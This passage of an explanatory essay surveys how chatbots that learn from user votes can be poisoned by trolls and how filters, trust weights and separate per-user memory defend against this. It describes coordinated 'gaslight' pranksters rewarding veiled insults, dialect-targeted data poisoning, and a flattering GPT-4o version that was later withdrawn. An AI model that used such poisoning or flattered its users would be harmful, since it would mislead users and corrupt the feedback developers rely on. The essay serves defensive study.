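None of these studies documents a confirmed attack through votes on a commercial chatbot. Such an attack could be hard to notice if it affected only replies on an obscure subject, and a company that did notice might not announce it.

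Attackers have used feedback against other commercial systems, however. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how much they changed the filter. People also abuse feedback without a financial motive. In 2017, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its app store rankings.

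## Deciding whose feedback to learn from

Meta built BlenderBot 3 partly to test whether a public chatbot could improve by learning from its users. The researchers knew what had happened to Tay and expected some users to be hostile. According to the *BlenderBot 3* paper, they planned to retrain the chatbot on large batches of conversations instead of updating it during conversations, and to develop training methods that could cope with hostile users.

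Paid annotators judged 31 percent of the users' messages in a sample of BlenderBot 3's conversations to be poor. They judged 42 percent of those, or about 13 percent of all the messages, to be rude or inappropriate. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), who report these figures in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, took them as a sign that there might be many trolls. But some of the poor messages were only off topic or confusing, and a user may change the subject out of boredom rather than to troll.

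### Judging messages and judging people

Ju and colleagues created a test called SafetyMix to compare ways of learning from a mixture of helpers and trolls. The learner is a small classifier, rather than a chatbot, that sorts messages into safe and unsafe.

The researchers started with messages that already had reliable labels. Half were deliberately hard to classify, such as insults without swear words. For each experiment, they divided 200 messages among imaginary users, about ten each. Helpers kept the correct labels, while trolls, who made up half the users, changed some or all of theirs.

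To find the bad labels, the researchers split the messages into several groups. They trained a classifier on all but one group and checked whether its predictions matched the users' labels for the remaining group. They repeated this for each group. A mismatch makes a label suspicious but doesn't prove it wrong, because the classifier has learned from trolls too.

A message filter removes every message with a suspicious label. A user filter removes every message from a user who has too many suspicious labels. The researchers also combined the two, first removing all messages from the worst users and then the suspicious messages from everyone else. The table shows the final classifier's error rate on clean test messages. Guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent.

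| Trolls in the mixture | No filter | Message filter | User filter | Both | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Ordinary: reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master: the same, but with hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy: label 80% at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe: call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
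| Unsafe: call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight: send only hard unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Ordinary trolls raised the error from 4 to 31 percent, and the combined filter brought it down to 12. A user's record helps because one suspicious label could be an honest mistake, but eight out of ten probably aren't. The user filter alone did less well because it also discarded part-time trolls' correct labels.

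The combined filter also removed many correctly labeled messages. In the test with ordinary trolls, only 54 percent of the messages it removed had wrong labels. This matters to the people whose votes a company discards, though it may not matter to a company with millions of votes.

Ju and colleagues also tried a gentler way of using a person's record. It gives each message a score, and the developer removes messages that score too low:

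score = α × f(this message) + (1 − α) × average f of the user's other messages

Here f is the probability the classifier gives the label the user chose. Suppose α is 0.5 and the developer removes any example that scores below 0.5. Two users label the same veiled insult safe, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.4. If the first user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.65 and the developer keeps that user's example. The second user's example scores only 0.35 if their other labels average 0.3, so the developer removes it. This method left an error of 15 percent with ordinary trolls, and it did no damage when every user was a helper.

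The researchers then tried the idea on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users. An existing safety classifier identified poor messages more accurately when it also used the same person's other messages. But the annotators had judged only whether each message was a good response. The test therefore shows that the method can find bad conversation, but someone who converses badly can still teach the chatbot something, as when a user swears at it but may be right that its answer was useless.

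### Trolls who back one another up

None of the filters helped against gaslight trolls. Even the combined filter left an error of 28 percent, compared with 21 percent without a filter.

Ju and colleagues point out that nobody in this experiment labelled a disguised insult correctly. The helpers sent only ordinary messages, so the classifier learned about disguised insults only from people who called them safe. When it checked one gaslight troll's labels, it tended to agree with them because it had learned from the other gaslight trolls. The message filter then mostly harmed the helpers. Only 29 percent of the messages it removed had wrong labels, and it missed 88 percent of the messages that did.

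This doesn't explain the user filter's result. The filter removed 63 percent of the gaslight trolls' messages and no one else's, yet the error rose to 38 percent. The researchers give no reason, and with only 200 training messages, some results may be due to chance.

A group of pranksters could do something similar to a chatbot by coaxing veiled insults out of it and giving each one a thumbs-up. As with the false claims about wags, nobody else would be voting on the subject, and the pranksters' records would look consistent.

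### Making use of reliable liars

SafetyMix's filters depend on helpers to expose the trolls. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) borrows a different method from essay marking, where some examiners are harsher than others. Several users label each message, and a statistical model called latent class analysis estimates how each user behaves.

Suppose three people label the same messages safe or unsafe, and the third always disagrees with the other two. The model divides the messages into two groups without using their words, and estimates how likely each person is to label a message from each group safe. It then uses these estimates to improve the groups, and repeats the process until the groups stop changing.

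At this point the model has two groups, but the answers don't show which one is safe, because the same answers could come from two helpers and a troll or from two trolls and a helper. Ilagan assumes the larger group is safe, since a decent chatbot should produce safe replies more than half the time.

Latent class analysis works better with trolls who are almost always wrong than with trolls who answer at random. A person who is wrong 95 percent of the time is as informative as one who is right 95 percent of the time, once the developer knows to reverse the answers, but random answers provide no information. Ilagan simulated 50 users, with five of them labelling each message. In one case, 90 percent of the users were trolls who reversed 95 percent of their labels. A majority vote would then be wrong about 98 percent of the time, but latent class analysis recovered the correct labels with high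 accuracy. When the trolls labelled at random instead, it did badly, and sometimes worse than a majority vote.

Ilagan did not compare the method directly with the SafetyMix filters. The method also needs several people to judge each reply, which means showing them parts of other users' conversations. Real pranksters are rarely wrong about everything. A prankster who rewards a parrot for swearing may also sincerely ignore its gibberish, so reversing all of that person's votes would teach the parrot to talk nonsense.

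A more recent method doesn't need several people to rate the same thing. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater a trust value, which the training program learns together with the reward:

probability of preferring A to B = σ(trust × (reward of A − reward of B))

The program learns from a rater's choices if the rater's trust value is positive, mostly ignores them if it is near zero, and reverses them if it is negative. The researchers simulated every mix of reliable, random and hostile raters in a group of ten. When reliable raters outnumbered hostile ones, about 99 percent of the time the program learned a reward that favored what the reliable raters wanted. When hostile raters were in the majority, it learned the reverse of what the reliable raters wanted.

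The cause is the same ambiguity that Ilagan faced. If every reward and every trust value changes sign, the formula makes the same predictions. Ilagan resolves the ambiguity by assuming that most replies are good, while Hosseini and colleagues assume that most opinionated raters are good. Their program also has to start with neutral rewards. When it started from large random rewards, it reached the correct signs in only 36 percent of runs with three reliable raters and one hostile one. They used simulated robots, not chatbots, to test whether the method helps a system behave better.

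*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a related idea to language models by giving less weight to unreliable raters. One of the two datasets it uses doesn't record who gave which rating, so the researchers had to use a rough substitute. Public chatbots have the added problem that a user with a bad record can open a new account.

### Careless voters and exaggerators

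Many bad votes come from people who aren't paying attention. ChatGPT sometimes has users pick the better of two replies, and some click on one without comparing them. A company can test paid annotators with questions that have known answers, but it can't test users this way because they choose their own questions.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest using models of different quality to generate the two replies a user compares. If attentive people prefer the stronger model 74 percent of the time, an attentive user should choose it in about 37 of 50 comparisons, while someone who clicks at random will choose it in about 25. The developer only has to count how often each user picks the stronger model, without judging the replies.

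Cai and Li simulated 400 users and kept the votes of the 80 percent who seemed most attentive. In four tests, training on these votes instead of everyone's raised the model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both replies came from the same model, the filter made no difference, because attentive and careless users looked alike. The method doesn't account for hostile users. In its simplest form, it also assumes that everyone would prefer the stronger model equally often, so a careful user with unusual tastes may look careless.

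Other users pay attention but exaggerate. Suppose five people rate how informal a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the developer sets the chatbot's informality to the average, it will be 4, but the person who wants a 6 can raise it to 4.8 by answering 10. If the developer uses the median, the middle answer, the setting stays at 4 despite the exaggeration.

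A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods of learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case, one person can ruin the result for everyone by exaggerating, for example by claiming to care enormously about something that matters to nobody.

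Complete protection against manipulation can also make a system much less satisfying to its raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with 100 raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than a hundredth of the average satisfaction that the best possible system would provide. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections. Roughly, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either let one particular voter decide everything or only ever choose between the same two options.

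One proposed compromise is to estimate each person's preferences separately and take the median for each feature of the replies. People then have only a small incentive to exaggerate, which shrinks as each person supplies more ratings. This works if the developer can adjust the features independently, such as making replies less formal without making them longer. But a median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If three users in five mildly enjoy crude jokes and the other two can't bear them, the median still favours the jokes.

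A strategyproof method also doesn't stop pranksters who vote honestly. Someone who gives a swearing parrot a treat because it made them laugh is reporting a real preference, and the developer has to decide whether that preference should count.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for asking people to rate replies. Raters may stand in for the designers, provide evidence about facts, or have the authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. The essay recommends dividing ratings into separate questions and choosing the right role for each. Ratings of whether a reply was understandable are evidence, so a developer has good reason to ignore careless ones. If users have authority over how rude a chatbot may be, it's harder for the developer to justify discarding votes it dislikes.

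### Whose English the filter removes

A developer who wants to exclude abusive users needs a way to recognise abuse, but automatic filters often mistake dialect for it. Sap et al. (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that models trained on widely used hate-speech collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Part of the problem came from the annotators, who were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was in.

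Judging people by their whole record can magnify this bias. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless messages in standard English and 20 percent in African American English, and the developer discards the feedback of anyone with at least three flagged messages out of ten. If the errors are otherwise random, this rule excludes 7 percent of harmless users who write standard English and 32 percent of those who write African American English, so a twofold gap in wrongly flagged messages becomes a more than fourfold gap in excluded users.

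Newer filters have similar problems. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five publicly available systems in 11 languages on pairs of similar-looking messages, one harmful and one harmless. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Roman letters.

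Filters can have more trouble with friendly uses of slurs than with friendly swearing. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 test of four hate-speech detectors, which almost always classified harmless swearing correctly, as in "That's a great fucking idea," but did so for only 18 to 40 percent of harmless messages in which people used a slur for their own group with pride or affection. The training data probably contained many examples of friendly swearing and few of friendly slurs. Sabadin and colleagues also cite a study in which a toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts, partly because it treated playful insults as sincere.

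The bias can enter training through the reward as well as the filter. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated 1,843 test examples into African American English and gave both versions to 17 reward models. On average, the models preferred the correct reply 4 percentage points less often on the translations. One model preferred a refusal to the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred a reply that gave the number when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

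All 17 models also gave the translated replies lower scores than the originals. However, the translation program followed fixed rules, and its sentences can sound unnatural. On texts written by people, only six models scored mainstream English higher, while nine scored African American English higher and two showed no clear difference. The translated replies may therefore have scored lower partly because the translation was clumsy.

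Language models can favour standard English even before anyone filters user feedback. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models tended to continue in standard English even when the preceding text was in African American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" had the strongest effect. One likely reason is that developers also filter pre-training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research which found that quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove the dialect, and that it makes up at most 0.18 percent of the documents in major collections. Feedback from speakers of the dialect could correct this imbalance, but only if developers don't filter it out.

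Leaving out the filter doesn't solve the problem either. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, found that a small amount of poisoned training data made models significantly more toxic towards users who wrote in African American English but hardly affected replies to standard English. The people whose feedback a filter is most likely to discard may also be the ones trolls harm most when there is no filter.

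Sabadin and colleagues suggest judging messages by what they do, such as threatening or isolating someone, instead of by their vocabulary, but they have not tested a system that works this way. A developer could also judge a person's votes separately from the language they write in, since speaking a dialect is not evidence of whether someone votes sincerely.

Even a fair filter would miss some harmful data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

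### Keeping each user's lessons separate

A developer that can't reliably identify bad teachers can still limit how many people each teacher affects. One way is to freeze the model's weights and keep a separate record of what each user wants. If a prankster then teaches the assistant to swear, other users mostly won't hear it.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. A small model turns a user's remarks into notes such as "when coding, include type hints". The assistant can't read every note each time, so the system learns which ones to show it. The system becomes less likely to show the same notes again if the user's next message contains a word like "incorrect" or "redo", and more likely if it contains a word like "thanks".

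In tests with simulated users, the system solved about as many maths and coding problems as an assistant that wrote itself notes after each session, but its users had to repeat their preferences less often. The system would misread "thanks for trying" as praise, as Kongsilp's program did, but the mistake would affect only the person who said it.

Local learning gives less protection to users who teach an assistant to harm them. An assistant that learns separately from each user could learn to encourage that user's dangerous impulses, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did, and nobody else's feedback would correct it.

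The other drawback is that users can't benefit from one another's lessons. If one of Goertzel's parrots learned a new word, the others wouldn't know it, and each owner would have to teach English from the beginning. This matters less for a chatbot that already speaks English and only needs to learn that its user dislikes bullet points.

An assistant with frozen weights can still pass lessons to other assistants if they share notes. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe a shared memory made by their employer, The Memory Company. After each task, an assistant writes down a rule that every assistant connected to the memory can find later. In simulated banking conversations, an assistant told only whether each task had succeeded raised its success rate to 1.6 times the original. When it also received the correct solution after a failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times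 the original.

These figures probably overstate how much an assistant would learn from the public. The researchers gave the assistant the same 97 tasks four times, so it could use the solution from one attempt in the next. The feedback was also always correct. In a real shared memory, a false rule could spread to everyone as quickly as a true one. One advantage of notes over weights is that a person can read a bad note and delete it.

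### Testing before each update

A developer who wants everyone to benefit from user feedback can collect it for a while, train a new version and test it before releasing it. Meta planned to do this with BlenderBot 3, and Cursor does it every few hours. The delay also gives the developer time to build a record of each user and notice when many new accounts suddenly praise the same thing.

Testing should catch a general collapse. When some of Kongsilp's shopping models collapsed overnight, a test the next morning would have given enough reason to reject the update. Testing is much less likely to catch a change that appears only with certain users or after a particular phrase. It also won't find a problem it doesn't measure, as OpenAI learned with the flattering version of GPT-4o that it had to withdraw.

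Going back to an earlier version of the model removes both the bad and the good lessons from an update. Unless the developer also finds the feedback that caused the bad lessons, the next round of training may teach them again. Smaller updates make that feedback easier to find, but each update then contains fewer votes and is more sensitive to unusual ones. Ju and colleagues did not test whether the system would accumulate errors over repeated rounds of learning or correct itself.

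### The case for continuing to learn

The simplest defence is not to learn from users at all. This stops people from poisoning the chatbot with their votes and lets the developer test one fixed version thoroughly. Users can still make it say offensive things in their own conversations, but that doesn't change what it says to anyone else.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that it is often a mistake to stop a system from learning after release. They believe it should keep learning if it receives a useful reward and its surroundings are too complicated to master in advance. Those surroundings change because users adapt to the system, the world changes independently of it, its owners change their goals, and people bring it situations that nobody foresaw. A chatbot that stopped learning would miss new slang and might keep using a word after it had become an insult.

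They give two commercial examples. Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, learns from whether people accept its suggestions. An update trained this way made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its system for matching drivers with passengers learn from the results in real time, and earned over $30 million a year in extra revenue.

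Behdin and colleagues also answer the objection that a fixed system is safer. They argue that a fixed system gets worse as the world changes and that people must then retrain it, which has its own risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version that can take over if the learning system misbehaves.

This is a good argument for updating a chatbot, but a weaker one for updating it quickly. Behdin and colleagues accept that regular retraining is a form of continual learning, but object that people usually decide when to retrain, whereas a system could decide for itself. For a system that manages drivers, waiting for people to decide may waste useful information. English changes more slowly than traffic, so a chatbot loses little if someone spends a few weeks checking what its users have taught it.

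They also limit their claim to systems with a reward that developers can trust, and give clicks, revenue and accepted suggestions as examples. Those numbers accurately record what people did, but not whether a customer clicked on a true statement or a flattering one, or whether the person who accepted a Japanese letter could read it.
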